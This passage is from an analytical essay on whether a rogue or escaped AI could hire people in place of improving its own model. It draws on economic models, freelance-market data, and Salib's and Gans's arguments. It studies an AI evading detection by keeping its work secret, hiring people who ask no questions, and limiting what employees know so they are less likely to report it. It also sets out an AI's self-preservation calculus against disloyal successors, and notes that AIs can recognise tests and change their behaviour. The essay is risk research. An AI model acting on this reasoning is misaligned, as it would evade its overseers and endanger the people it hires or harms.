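An AI could be the specialist in such an organization, and might support a very large staff by answering hundreds of questions at once. But in a field where the AI knows less than the people it hires, it would have to pass the hard problems to a human specialist. Hiring more ordinary workers would then only lengthen the queue of questions for that person. The specialist wouldn't have to be an employee. Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg (2005) show in *Organization and Inequality in a Knowledge Economy* that markets for consulting and referrals can achieve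 the same division of knowledge as a firm. An AI could therefore buy individual answers, provided someone has them to sell.

The model assumes that workers know when they have failed to solve a problem, so that they can pass it up the hierarchy. A worker who wrongly believes a problem is solved will not pass it on. The hierarchy also only moves knowledge around, so a problem too hard for its best specialist stays unsolved.

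### Aum Shinrikyo

The Japanese religious group Aum Shinrikyo had plenty of money and trained staff, but fell far short of its technical aims. In the mid-1990s, it had around 10,000 followers in Japan, including young scientists and doctors. Estimates of its wealth range from hundreds of millions of dollars to more than a billion. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, wanted weapons that could kill vast numbers of people.

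As far as anyone knows, the group's biological weapons program killed nobody. Its chemical attacks, including the one on the Tokyo subway in 1995, killed about 20 people and injured thousands, but production never came close to what the leaders had planned.

Richard Danzig and colleagues interviewed imprisoned Aum members for a 2011 study by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. They found that Aum's strict hierarchy made it easy to start and fund the programs but distorted how the group developed and assessed them. Aum drew its staff from its own believers, which limited its expertise. People who depended on Asahara's favor also had good reason not to tell him that a project was going badly, and a bigger budget would not necessarily have made their reports more honest.

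A rich organization might still succeed where Aum failed. Danzig and colleagues judged Aum's chemical program more capable than the subway attack suggests, and found that actual and expected police action disrupted the group's plans. A rogue AI might also understand technical work far better than Asahara did. But an AI with a criminal project would need the same secrecy. It couldn't openly advertise for the best people or ask independent experts to review the work, and anybody it did ask might go to the police.

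### What a tireless manager could change

Brooks, Coase and Garicano were writing about human managers, who run out of time and attention. A capable AI could hire experts who know more than it does about their fields, write detailed instructions for each person without getting tired, and supervise hundreds of people at once. These abilities could overcome some of the limits above, but not all.

It works best for coordination. If 50 people each deal only with the AI, they need 50 lines of communication instead of the 1,225 needed to connect every pair. A human manager would soon be overwhelmed by so many conversations, but an AI could run several copies of itself that share notes. Keeping those notes accurate can be hard, as Luna's lost staff schedule showed, but better software can probably solve that problem. Workers would still have to coordinate some tasks themselves. Two people carrying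 a heavy machine down a staircase have to talk to each other because they can't wait for a message from their manager.

The AI's patience would also improve its instructions. In the Stanford projects, more than 90% of the changes to the plan came from people below the leader, so a manager who answers questions at any hour and revises the plan at once may be more useful than one who writes a perfect plan at the start. But instructions cannot give a beginner the skill that comes from ten years of practice. The AI would have to hire someone who already has that skill, and would lose access to it when that person left.

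An AI could also choose and check its workers more thoroughly than most employers can. Shahidi and colleagues cite a large study in which job seekers did better when an AI interviewed them than when a human did. That suggests AI can be good at interviewing, but human recruiters still decided whom to hire. An AI that inspects every piece of work, instead of one in ten, is more likely to catch bad work, so it can pay less or trust the results more. Checking only helps if the AI can recognize bad work. If it hires a lawyer because it doesn't understand the law, it can't judge the advice by rereading it. It would do better to learn some law itself, which would also make every lawyer it hired more useful.

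Supervision helps least with work that can't be divided among people. The AI can replace a crowd with one outstanding expert, as the world team could have done by following Krush's advice to the end, but it can't buy more skill than the best willing person has. In some fields, the AI could already get more skill from a machine. Ordinary chess programs now play far better than any human, so hiring Kasparov wouldn't help an AI win a game of chess.

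## How far purchases can replace a better model

A rogue AI that can't improve its own model can still spend more on hired work. How much that helps depends on how easily hired work can replace the AI's own. Economists have a standard formula for this kind of substitution, which they usually apply to workers and machines, but it can also describe an AI and the people it pays.

### Hiring ten times as many people

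The formula combines the two kinds of work into a single output:

*Y* = [0.5 × *M*^ρ + 0.5 × *H*^ρ]^(1/ρ)

- *Y* is effective output, meaning how much the AI gets done in total.
- *M* is the AI's own work, such as planning, reasoning and checking. A better model raises *M*.
- *H* is hired work.
- The two 0.5s are weights, which make the AI's work and hired work equally important at the start.
- ρ (the Greek letter rho) sets how easily one kind of work can replace the other. It can be any number up to 1.

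The value of ρ is hard to interpret directly, so economists usually convert it into the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma):

σ = 1 / (1 − ρ)

If hired work becomes 1% cheaper relative to the AI's own work, an AI that minimizes the cost of its output will use about σ% more hired work for each unit of its own. The higher σ is, the more easily the AI can replace its own work with hired work.

Suppose the AI starts with *M* = 1 and *H* = 1, so *Y* = 1. It then hires ten or a hundred times as many equally good people, while its own work stays the same.

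| σ | *Y* when *H* = 10 | *Y* when *H* = 100 | Highest possible *Y* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | No limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | No limit |

A simple example shows why there is a ceiling at σ = 0.5. Suppose a job takes the AI an hour to plan and hired workers another hour to carry out. With ten times as many workers, the second step takes six minutes, so the job takes 66 minutes instead of 120 and the AI gets 1.8 times as much done. Planning is the bottleneck because it would still take an hour even if the workers finished instantly, so the AI could never get more than twice as much done, however much it spent on workers.

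At σ = 1, ρ is zero and the formula is undefined because it divides by zero. Economists instead use the square root of *M* × *H*, which *Y* approaches as ρ approaches zero. At σ = 2, either kind of work can largely replace the other, and extra hiring keeps increasing *Y*.

The value of σ also affects whether the AI should next hire more work or do more itself. Once *H* is 10, doubling the hired work again raises output by less than 5% at σ = 0.5, while doubling the AI's own work raises it by 83%. At σ = 2, doubling the hired work raises output by 73%, compared with 21% for doubling the AI's own work.

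The gain from hiring more workers also depends on the weights. In parcel delivery, workers do nearly everything, so hired work might have a weight of 0.9 and the AI's work 0.1. Ten times as many workers would then raise output to 5.3 times its original level, even at σ = 0.5. For a job that is mostly the AI's own thinking, with the weights reversed, output would rise to only 1.1 times its original level.

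Nobody has published a measurement of σ for an AI and the people it hires, and the closest estimates are for other pairs of inputs. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* quotes a passage by the research group Epoch that cites an estimate of 0.7 for labor and capital in American manufacturing. At that value, hiring ten times as many people would raise output to 2.4 times its original level, and no amount of hiring could raise it above about 5 times. But factory workers and their machines are a poor guide to an AI and the people it hires. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) applies the same kind of formula to AI companies, where the two inputs are research compute and the thinking that goes into research. That subject is closer, but neither input is the kind of hired work a rogue AI would buy.

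A single σ is also too simple. *GATE* (2025), which presents an economic model of AI automation, uses one fixed ρ for human and AI labor but calls this quite simplified, because the real patterns are probably much richer and change over time. For a rogue AI, σ would differ from task to task. The formula therefore helps show what the answer depends on, but it can't predict how powerful a particular AI would become.

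### A chain of ten steps

The formula treats work as an amount, but many plans fail because of a single mistake. Suppose a plan has ten steps that must all succeed, and a different person carries out each one with a 90% chance of success. The plan then has about a 35% chance of succeeding (0.9^10).

This way of thinking about production comes from the economist Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, which takes its name from the rubber seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Kremer describes each worker by a number *q*, the share of the product's full value that survives that worker's task on average. Leaving out equipment, the expected output of a process with *n* tasks is

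*q*₁ × *q*₂ × … × *q*ₙ × *n* × *B*

where *B* is the output per worker if nobody makes a mistake. Because the *q*s multiply, one very bad worker can ruin the work of everyone else.

Kremer assumed that two mediocre workers can't replace one good one within a chain, and he gave the examples of advertising copywriters, chefs and quarterbacks. This is too pessimistic for simple errands. If the AI can recognize a failure, it can hire two people for each step and use whichever result is good. In a chain of ten steps where each worker independently fails 10% of the time, both workers on a step fail only 1% of the time, so the whole chain succeeds about 90% of the time. If there is no hurry, the AI can hire the second person only when the first fails, which takes about 11 jobs on average instead of 20.

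Collins, in *O-ring and foolproof sectors*, describes a distinction by the economist Garett Jones that helps separate the two situations. In "foolproof" work, such as cleaning and gardening, a less skilled worker is slower but doesn't ruin the product, so a couple of them can replace a skilled one. In O-ring work, a less skilled worker can ruin the product, so no number of them can replace a skilled one.

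The improvement from 35% to 90% also requires the two workers to fail independently. They might not, because the same AI instructs both. Suppose half of all failures come from unclear instructions that mislead both workers. Hiring two people per step then raises the chain's chance of success to only 58%. The AI would do better to write clearer instructions than to hire a third person.

The AI's plan has so far been assumed to be correct. If its plans are right only half the time, even perfect workers will carry out a wrong plan the other half.

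| | One worker per step | Two workers per step |
|---|---|---|
| Plan is right 50% of the time | 17% | 45% |
| Plan is right 90% of the time | 31% | 81% |

Hiring extra workers has made the execution more reliable but has not improved the planning. A third worker at each step would raise the chance of success from 45% to just under 50%, and no further hiring for those steps could raise it above 50%. At that point, a better planner would help much more than additional workers.

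The table also shows that good planning and good workers make each other more valuable. Improving the plan adds 14 percentage points with one worker per step and 36 with two. Kremer found the same pattern in his model, in which hiring another skilled worker most benefits firms whose existing workers are skilled. He used this to explain why secretaries at investment banks earn more than those at ordinary bank branches. A rogue AI with a better model might have reason to spend more on hiring, and to hire better people, because a careless worker would waste a better plan.

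Money can help with planning indirectly, because the AI can pay to try a new plan if the first one fails without doing lasting damage. If two plans each had a 45% chance of success and were independent, at least one would succeed about 70% of the time. But both plans come from the same model, which may make the same mistake twice. Some failures also rule out a second attempt, for example if a worker goes to the police.

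In one version of Kremer's model, workers complete the stages in order and notice mistakes immediately. The best workers then do the last stages, because a mistake there destroys the most valuable work. Kremer's example is Rembrandt, who let assistants prepare the canvas and paint most of a figure but painted the face and hands himself. A mistake in the plan, however, comes at the beginning and may go unnoticed until the end. An AI that used its best thinking only to inspect the finished work would discover such a mistake after it had paid everyone.

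### Errands, advice, law, persuasion, strategy and research

More hiring can make up for a weaker model much better on some tasks a rogue AI might want to do than on others. The last column of the table is a judgment rather than a measurement.

| Task | What the AI can buy | What it still has to supply | Can more hiring make up for a weaker model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical errands | Hands, eyes and transport | Clear instructions | Mostly |
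| Expert advice | Answers that somebody already knows | Good questions and a choice of adviser | Partly |
| Legal standing | A company, a signature, a lawyer | Decisions for the company to carry out | Hardly, after the first few purchases |
| Persuasion | Messengers and attention | Something convincing to say | For reach, but much less for trust |
| Long-range strategy | Forecasts and criticism | The goal and most of the plan | Hardly |
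| Research | Experiments and routine analysis | A choice of what to investigate | Partly |

**Physical errands** suit hiring best. An AI can't move a crate by reasoning, so it needs people, but it doesn't have to be very clever to tell a courier where to go. Failures are also fairly easy to recognize, especially if the worker has to send evidence. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) examined 779 task listings from the end of May 2026, nearly all of them on RentAHuman. Of these, 48.5% required some action in the physical world and 37.1% asked for a photograph as proof.

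YeckehZaare also compared accounts that the platform labels as agents or bots with accounts it labels as human. Physical action, proof of location or repeated checks appeared in 75% of the agents' listings and 55% of the humans', as one would expect if AI customers mainly buy what they lack. The comparison was exploratory, the listings were not a random sample, and people may run some of the accounts labeled as agents.

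**Expert advice** is harder to classify because it can either replace the AI's own knowledge or add to it. An AI that already understands most of a chemistry problem can ask a precise question and build on the answer, while a weaker one might need weeks of an expert's time and still misapply the result. But routine advice replaces work the AI would otherwise do itself. So σ could be well above 1 for a standard contract and well below 1 for a new kind of legal dispute.

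**Legal standing** can hardly be measured as an amount, because one company is enough to sign a lease and having ten doesn't help. As σ approaches zero, *Y* in the formula approaches whichever of *M* and *H* is smaller, so increasing only the larger one achieves nothing. Spare companies protect against losing the first, but beyond that the AI's power depends on what it decides to do with them. A better model can't replace the company either, because a bank requires an owner's name however well the AI argues.

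In **persuasion**, money mostly buys reach. An AI can pay people to deliver leaflets, make phone calls or follow an account, and these workers are nearly interchangeable. Trust is harder to buy because it belongs to particular people. Paid followers can't replace a doctor whom patients have known for twenty years, and the doctor may refuse to sell a recommendation. A better model may find more convincing words, but a trusted person may still have to deliver them.

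**Long-range strategy** is the task where hiring helps least. The AI can buy forecasts, market research and criticism of separate parts of its plan. But to get useful advice on the whole plan, it would have to tell the adviser what the plan is for. An adviser who knows only one part may give excellent advice about it but miss a serious flaw in the plan as a whole. An AI with harmless-looking aims could reveal more and buy much better strategic advice.

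**Research** combines most of these. Hired technicians can repeat an experiment under a hundred conditions, and the AI can recognize a clear result. Choosing the right experiment is much more like the planning step in the chain. If the AI keeps investigating the wrong question, a larger laboratory will only let it run the wrong experiments faster. How far experiments can replace ideas is disputed even for ordinary AI research, and Epoch says in its passage on manufacturing that it knows of no good estimate of how far one can replace the other.

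Some steps in a task can be cheaper for an AI to do itself, even if a person would do them better. For example, suppose a step costs an AI $6 and a human would charge $4. If explaining the step costs another $2 and checking it costs $2, the human costs $8. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and Immorlica, 2026) models work as a sequence of dependent steps and shows that a firm may do best to let AI perform a whole run of them, including some at which humans have the advantage. The paper also finds that AI is more likely to carry out a step in practice if it carries out the neighboring steps. A rogue AI would therefore probably buy larger, self-contained jobs rather than single steps in the middle of its own reasoning.

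### Freelance prices and better models

Upwork's typical hourly rates for 2026 show how much human thinking a rogue AI could buy with $100,000, the budget Andon Labs gave its AI shop manager, Luna.

| Experience | Typical hourly rate | Hours that $100,000 buys |
|---|---|---|
| Beginner | $10 to $25 | 4,000 to 10,000 |
| Intermediate | $25 to $60 | 1,700 to 4,000 |
| Expert | $60 to $120 or more | At most 1,700 |

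At $120 an hour, the money would pay one expert full time for about five months. Rates vary by profession. Writers and editors average $15 to $40 an hour and programmers $21 to $55, according to Upwork's *How Much Can Freelancers Make in 2026?*

Many freelancers earn less than these figures suggest. For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) recruited 358 freelancers who had earned an average of $23,364 on Upwork over an average of 2,341 hours, or about $10 an hour. A rogue AI could therefore easily afford the work of many experienced people, but it might soon have little reason to buy it because models are learning to do the same jobs.

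The Remote Labor Index measures how well AI agents can do paid freelance work. Mazeika and colleagues collected 240 finished freelance projects in fields such as architecture, game development and data analysis. The average project had cost $633 and taken 28.9 hours, although half had cost $200 or less. AI agents received the same brief and files as the freelancer, and human evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least equal to the original. In October 2025, the best agent passed on 6 of the 240 projects (2.5%).

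By July 2026, the best AI agent could complete about 16% of the 240 projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives 15.8% for Anthropic's Fable 5, while Clark (2026) reported 16.1% in *Import AI 464*. That is about twice the 8.3% that Opus 4.8 reached. The agents also had better supporting software than before, so better models account for only part of the improvement. An AI that needed all 240 projects done would have had to hire people for 234 of them the previous October and for about 202 in July.

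Developers have released stronger models since then. *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, a leaderboard from Snorkel AI, which sells training data, covers 122 long professional tasks. The top models, including Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, pass 41% to 46% of them. Testers can verify the outcomes, which probably makes these tasks easier for AI than freelance work in which a client has to like the result, so these pass rates aren't comparable with the figure for freelance work.

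Even a model that can do a job may not know when it has done it well. Mazeika and colleagues used human evaluators because automated systems couldn't yet judge such varied work. A rogue AI that did 38 of the 240 projects to a professional standard would also produce about 200 that fell short, and it might not be able to tell which ones. It could therefore still benefit from hiring people to check its work after it no longer needs them to produce it. Checking is also much cheaper, since the evaluators needed only a fraction of the time the projects had taken.

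Ordinary companies have already started to replace freelancers with AI. *Payrolls to Prompts* (Stevens, 2026) uses payment records from Ramp, a company that manages business spending. Among firms that had bought freelance work online before ChatGPT appeared, the share of spending that went to freelance sites fell from 0.66% at the end of 2021 to 0.14% in the third quarter of 2025. The share that went to OpenAI and Anthropic rose from zero to 2.85%. More than half of the firms that had used freelance sites in the spring of 2022 spent nothing on them three years later.

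Stevens estimates that the firms most dependent on freelancers spent 3 cents more on AI for every dollar they cut from freelance work. For a middle group, the figure was 30 cents. The gap between these estimates is a reason for caution, and Stevens suspects the true figure lies between them. The estimates leave out engineers' time and computing costs, and the most dependent firms may have been on a different spending trend before ChatGPT. Payment records also can't show whether the AI did the same work as well as the freelancers had. Still, by both estimates, firms added far less AI spending than they cut from freelance work, and the data end before the strongest current models appeared.

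Skill has become less valuable on the freelance market too. *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization* (Siddiq and Zhang, 2026) studied 2.26 million Upwork contracts from January 2021 to March 2026. It used scores from earlier research to rank job categories by exposure, meaning how much a language model could speed up their tasks. Translation scored 0.80, most legal work 0.15 and photography 0.02. After ChatGPT's release, the number of contracts in the most exposed category fell by about 7% compared with an unexposed category, and by about 10% in the last year of the data. Workers' education, experience and ratings also became less useful for predicting who got hired, while their prices became slightly more useful.

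Siddiq and Zhang think that clients increasingly see these workers as interchangeable, because AI makes their results more alike. Their evidence for a shift toward cheaper workers is fairly weak. When they randomly shuffled the exposure scores among job categories, about 12% of the shuffles produced a shift at least as large as the real one in the last year. The scores are also dated, with software development at 0.05 and graphic design at 0, which is hard to believe in 2026. If these categories are losing work to AI as well, the study underestimates the effect.

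For a rogue AI, the same trend means that hired thinking gradually loses its value. An AI has no reason to pay $40 for a translation that it can do equally well for a few cents of computing. The formula shows how the AI's dependence on hired workers would change. Suppose *M* rises from 1 to 10 while *H* stays at 1, and then every hired worker leaves. If σ is 2, as it might be for routine writing, output drops by 42%, compared with 75% before *M* rose. If σ is 1 or less, output drops to zero in both cases.

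Physical presence, signatures and trust may be closer to this second case. A better model still can't collect a parcel or sign as a company's human director. The Remote Labor Index excludes physical work and projects that require dealing with people, so its rising scores don't measure progress toward replacing humans in either. These services may even become more valuable to a better model, since it would have more plans that need them.

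Physical labor, legal signatures and human trust could each become less valuable for an AI to buy. Capable, affordable robots would reduce the need for hired physical labor, although the AI would then have to buy or rent the robots. A change in the law could let an AI sign for itself, or make a human signature worth less by requiring more than a name. If people learned that AIs often hired friendly people to act for them, they might trust strangers less, so paying a person to win trust would gain the AI less.

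### Rivals with better models and more money

The calculations so far compare a rogue AI with its own past, but its power over others also depends on how capable they are. The computer that beat Kasparov in a match in 1997 would play as well today as it did then, but it would lose to a free program on a phone. A rogue AI could fall behind in the same way, because companies and governments can build or rent the newest models, and they hire from the same pool of people.

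Suppose a rival has a model that does twice as much work as the rogue AI (*M* = 2 rather than *M* = 1) and buys ten units of hired work. How much hired work does the rogue AI need to match the rival?

| σ | The rival's output | Hired work the rogue AI needs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.3 | No amount is enough |
| 1 | 4.5 | 20 units |
| 2 | 5.2 | About 13 units |

If hired work is a good substitute for a better model, a rogue AI can make up for a weaker model by spending somewhat more than its rival. If it is a poor substitute, spending more won't close the gap. Either way, the AI needs a bigger budget or a better model than its rival, and a large company or government would normally have both. The rival can also hire openly, while a rogue AI may have to pay extra for discretion or settle for people who don't ask questions.

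An escaped AI would tend to fall further behind the leading models. One as good as the leading agent of October 2025 would have done about one-sixth as many freelance projects as the leading agent of July 2026. It could narrow the gap by paying for answers from a stronger model, but it would pay the same price as everyone else, and the company selling them could refuse to serve it.

Better rival models would also make it harder for the AI to earn money. Cognitive work is the most obvious thing for it to sell, and other models are making that work cheap. Clients won't pay an older model $40 for a translation if they can get one from a newer model for a few cents. Meanwhile, the price of a courier may not fall, so an AI that sold its own work to hire people would have to do more and more of it for each errand. A rogue AI that already had a large sum of money, or was willing to steal, would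 avoid much of this problem.

Most of the supposed rivals in the relative-power argument aren't competing with the rogue AI, which weakens the argument. A bank with a better model mostly uses it to assess loans and answer customers. The rogue AI has to overcome only the resources that others direct against it, which may be small until they know it exists. Law-abiding rivals also won't use some methods that the rogue AI might.

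Some goals don't require the AI to outcompete anyone. To keep running on a rented server, it needs only a small, steady income, and it can hurt people without being richer than they are. Aum Shinrikyo had far less money than the Japanese government and still killed people on the Tokyo subway. Rivals are a much bigger obstacle for an AI that wants to dominate a market or a country, because they would have a reason to use their better models and larger budgets against it.

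## Whether a rogue AI would rather buy help than improve itself

A rogue AI that was falling behind its rivals could try to catch up by improving its own model. Many writers on AI risk expect it to try, including Omohundro, who listed self-improvement among the basic AI drives. Salib thinks most AIs that could improve themselves would have good reasons not to. If he is right, a rogue AI might take money it would otherwise have spent on training and use it to hire people.

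### Salib's argument

Salib starts from three premises that other writers use to explain why a very capable AI could endanger humans:

- Alignment, which means getting an AI to pursue the goals its maker intends, is hard.
- An AI can be very good at reaching its goals whatever those goals are, so making it more capable doesn't make its goals better.
- Some things, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources, help with almost any goal.

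None of these premises depends on the maker being human. If an AI builds a more capable successor, the successor may have different goals, and it may have reason to take the first AI's resources or shut it down. The first AI therefore has the same reason to fear its successor that humans have to fear advanced AI. (Salib uses words like "fear" loosely. He needs only that the AI acts as if it were afraid.)

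He gives the example of an AI that makes paper clips, builds a stronger AI and tells it to collect the world's steel. The stronger AI then starts to take apart the hardware its maker runs on.

The paper clip AI could instead give its successor the same goal, but Salib describes two ways this could go wrong. In one, the first AI gets credit only for the clips it makes itself. A successor with a copy of that rule will get credit only for its own clips, so the two will compete for the same steel.

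The first AI could avoid this by having both systems share a single score. But an AI can learn to value something that only accompanied a high score in training. In one experiment, an AI earned points for opening chests, each of which required a key, and in training there were always fewer keys than chests. When researchers moved it to a setting with twice as many keys as chests, it still collected all the keys before opening the last chest.

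In the same way, the paper clip AI may have learned to value bending metal. Its successor might discover that casting clips is faster and learn to value casting instead. The successor would get a higher score, but the first AI would see it as a failure. The first AI also couldn't copy its own values into the successor, because a network's learned values are spread across billions of numbers that nobody yet knows how to interpret.

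An AI that retrains itself also risks changing its goals. Keeping a backup may not help, because an AI whose goals had changed would not want to restore the old ones.

Salib's argument applies mainly to new training and is weaker for milder improvements. He accepts that faster hardware would be fairly low-risk, though he suspects that even a large change in speed could affect an AI's priorities. He also warns that exact copies could compete with each other if each cares only about what it does itself. But an AI could delete its copies after each job, or write itself a better search tool without changing its goals.

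### The order in which three abilities arrive

Whether an AI would choose not to improve itself depends on three abilities: making the improvements, seeing the risk in them, and aligning the improved version with its present goals. Salib lists the six orders in which an AI could gain these abilities and gives a first estimate of how dangerous each order would be to humans.

| Order of arrival | What the AI does | Danger |
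|---|---|---|
| Improve, see risk, align | Improves for a while, then stops until it can align a successor | Moderate |
| Improve, align, see risk | Improves at once and never stops | High |
| See risk, improve, align | Waits until it can do both | Low |
| See risk, align, improve | Waits until it can do both | Low |
| Align, see risk, improve | Improves as soon as it can | High |
| Align, improve, see risk | Improves as soon as it can | High |

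He considers the third order by far the most likely because he expects easier abilities to arrive first. Seeing the risk requires an AI to understand that it has goals and that a stronger system might have different ones. Deliberately improving itself requires that understanding and great skill at machine learning. Aligning a successor is harder still, since there seem to be many more ways to build a capable AI than to build one with the right goals. Humans fit this pattern too. Most people understand the risk well enough to follow the plot of *Terminator 2*, a few can build better AI, and nobody has solved alignment.

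Salib therefore predicts that progress will level off for a time once AIs reach roughly human ability, "at least if AIs have their way". If alignment turns out to be the easier problem, he argues, humans would soon solve it too, and the world would be safer than it looks. This is reassuring about AIs that people still control, but learning to align new models would not change the goals of one that had already escaped.

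### Gans's model of an AI in the jungle

The economist Gans (2017), in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, had earlier reached a similar conclusion with a formal model. It describes a "jungle" economy in which the strong can take everything from the weak. People's strength ranges from 0 to 1. An AI starts at 0 but can spend resources to become stronger. If it reaches strength *y*, it gains

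∫₀^*y* *f*(*s*) d*s* − *c*(*y*)

where *f*(*s*) is what people of strength *s* own and *c*(*y*) is the cost of reaching *y*. The first part adds up the property of everyone weaker than the AI. If taking the next person's property always brings in more than the extra strength costs, the AI continues until it owns everything.

Gans also assumes that an AI can improve only by switching on other AIs with narrower goals, and that gaining power requires an AI that specializes in it. Such a specialist would be stronger than its maker and would want every resource it could get, including its maker's. The paper clip AI would then make no clips, so it never switches the specialist on. It does switch on research AIs, because they have no power and it can withhold resources from them. Gans's conclusion is narrower than Salib's, since the AI in Gans's argument still improves its technology and avoids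 only successors that seek power.

Gans (2018), in *AI and the paperclip problem*, accepts that his optimistic result depends on assuming that AIs can improve only through specialized models and that they can't solve alignment. Salib calls the paper excellent but considers both assumptions highly debatable. His first criticism is strong, because an AI that retrains itself doesn't have to hand power to a specialist. The second applies partly to his own argument, since the AIs he describes also hold back from improving themselves only until they can align a successor.

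Gans is too optimistic in concluding that AIs without power, which would get all their resources through voluntary trade, could not make humans worse off. A trade normally benefits the parties to it, but it can hurt others. If an AI pays a gang to burn down a warehouse, the trade benefits the gang but hurts the warehouse's owner. Hiring the gang also gives the AI a power that Gans assumes it would need a dangerous successor to get.

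### Why hiring looks safer

Salib's and Gans's arguments imply, though neither says so, that an AI can hire people without first solving alignment. Salib's paper doesn't discuss hiring, and Gans mentions trade only in general terms. A courier or a lawyer adds to what an AI can bring about without changing its weights, so its goals stay as they were. In Rozenshtein, Salib and Patja's podcast interview *Peter Salib on AI Self-Improvement* (2024), Salib names money and self-improvement as two things that the standard account expects almost any AI to seek. If fear rules out self-improvement, the AI can still seek money and spend it on people.

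Hired people don't share the AI's goals either. In the same interview, Salib compares alignment to writing an employment contract, which can never list everything a manager should and shouldn't do. But a disloyal employee is less dangerous than a disloyal successor, because the employee has ordinary human abilities and the successor is built to be more capable than the AI that made it.

| | Disloyal successor | Disloyal employee |
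|---|---|---|
| Motive | A goal that conflicts with the AI's | Money, fear, anger or conscience |
| Likely harm | Takes the AI's resources or shuts it down | Quits, steals, blackmails the AI or reports it |
| Limits | Few, if it is much more capable | What one person knows and can reach |
| Recovery | Perhaps none | Often possible, but less so after a report |

A rogue AI could survive most trouble with its employees. If one quits, the AI loses a few weeks finding a replacement. An employee who steals can take only what they have access to. Blackmail is worse because the employee can always demand more, and a report to the police could end the AI's plans just as completely as a hostile successor would.

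The risk that someone reports the AI also grows with the number of people it employs. If each employee independently has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one does is about 10% with 10 employees and 63% with 100. The AI can lower the risk by telling each person less, but then their advice will be worse.

### How much risk would be worth taking?

An AI wouldn't need to be certain of a successor's loyalty to build one. If a disloyal successor would leave it with nothing, an AI that only wants the best average result should accept any chance of disloyalty below

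1 − (value of the best alternative / value with a loyal successor)

Suppose the AI's prospects are worth 100 if it does nothing, 200 if it builds a loyal successor, and 0 if the successor is disloyal. It should then accept up to a 50% chance of disloyalty. This is a problem for Salib's argument, because even a large risk may not deter the AI.

Hiring changes the result by giving the AI a better alternative. If hired help would raise the value to 150, but with a 10% chance that somebody exposes the AI and it loses everything, hiring is worth 135 on average. The AI should now improve itself only if the chance of disloyalty is at most 32.5%.

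But if a loyal successor would be worth 1,000, the limit falls only from 90% to 86.5%. Being able to hire people could therefore lead a rogue AI to give up a modest improvement, but it would hardly affect the choice if the AI expected an enormous one.

### What each route requires

To retrain itself, an AI needs its own weights, enough computing power and good knowledge of machine learning. An escaped AI that runs on its own machine has the weights, but one that still runs on its developer's servers may be able to send emails and spend money without being able to read or change its weights.

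A rogue AI without research skill could download a better model that a company has published. This would be the easiest upgrade, but also the one that Salib's argument most clearly counts against, because that model's goals would come from somebody else's training. The AI could still use the model as a tool, provided it kept control of the money and made the decisions itself.

Hiring requires an income and an identity that people will accept. These can be hard to get, particularly for an employer that needs a bank account, but getting them takes much less skill than AI research. Luna recruited staff despite its weaknesses as a manager, and even GPT-4 found a willing TaskRabbit worker. A rogue AI could therefore probably buy small amounts of help well before it could improve itself, and it might hire people first for that reason alone.

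### Reasons it might improve itself anyway

A rogue AI might learn to align its own successors. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that AIs will probably improve themselves if they can. It suggests that an AI might become able to understand and edit its own weights, or to build a different kind of AI that is much easier to understand. Either would remove the obstacle Salib relies on.

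Researchers have studied how an agent could justify trusting a successor too complex for it to simulate. According to the survey *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026), idealized agents in formal models can preserve their goals under certain conditions. Researchers don't yet know whether this would hold for systems based on language models over a long series of updates.

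The AI's goals are less likely to survive a longer series of updates. If each update has a 98% chance of preserving them, 20 updates in a row have only about a 67% chance. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), which examines whether the United States could guarantee how its AI systems will behave, also predicts that many generations of AI will be harder to steer than one.

A cautious AI could test a successor before giving it any power. Human developers already test their AIs this way, but *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out that advanced AIs can often recognize a test and sometimes change their behavior. A successor might deceive its maker in the same way.

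The AI might also not care about its own continuity. This alone doesn't defeat Salib's argument, which depends on the AI caring about its goals. He notes that an AI might gladly accept replacement by a stronger system that fully shared its highest priorities. But an AI that cared only about its current task would have little reason to worry about what a successor did later. *Existential Indifference* (2026) proposes making AIs easier to control by training them to be somewhat like this. They would get no reward for surviving into the future, and would be rewarded for accepting shutdown and supporting successors. If somebody stole such an AI and told it to build a successor, though, it would have no selfish reason to refuse.

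Competition could also force the AI to take the risk. If its rivals kept improving, doing nothing might be worth only 50 instead of 100 in the calculation above. Without the option of hiring, the AI should then accept up to a 75% chance of disloyalty. Salib thinks AIs could avoid an arms race more easily than humans can, because they might show each other their code and there would be few of them at first. They might also sabotage human AI research. A rogue AI in hiding would find both difficult. It would have to reveal itself to any AI it wanted to make a deal with, and it would have to disrupt many companies at once to stop better models from appearing.

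Finally, the AI could pay for self-improvement by hiring machine-learning engineers and renting computers. This would combine the risks of both routes, because an engineer might copy the weights or report the project, and the successor could still be disloyal.

Money could reduce this last danger, however. Researchers already study how to read a network's goals, and many would accept funding for this work without suspecting its source. An AI that was afraid to improve itself could pay for alignment research and wait for the results. A rogue AI that seemed content to hire people might therefore only be postponing self-improvement until it could trust a successor.

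### AI research by AIs in 2026

AI systems now do much of the work of building better AI. Anthropic (2026) reports in *When AI builds itself* that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. People supervise that work, and the 26% figure is based on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

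OpenAI (2026) announced in *Research acceleration* that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities.

These figures come from companies with an interest in impressive results, and an independent test was less favorable. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected the agents' results in both cases.

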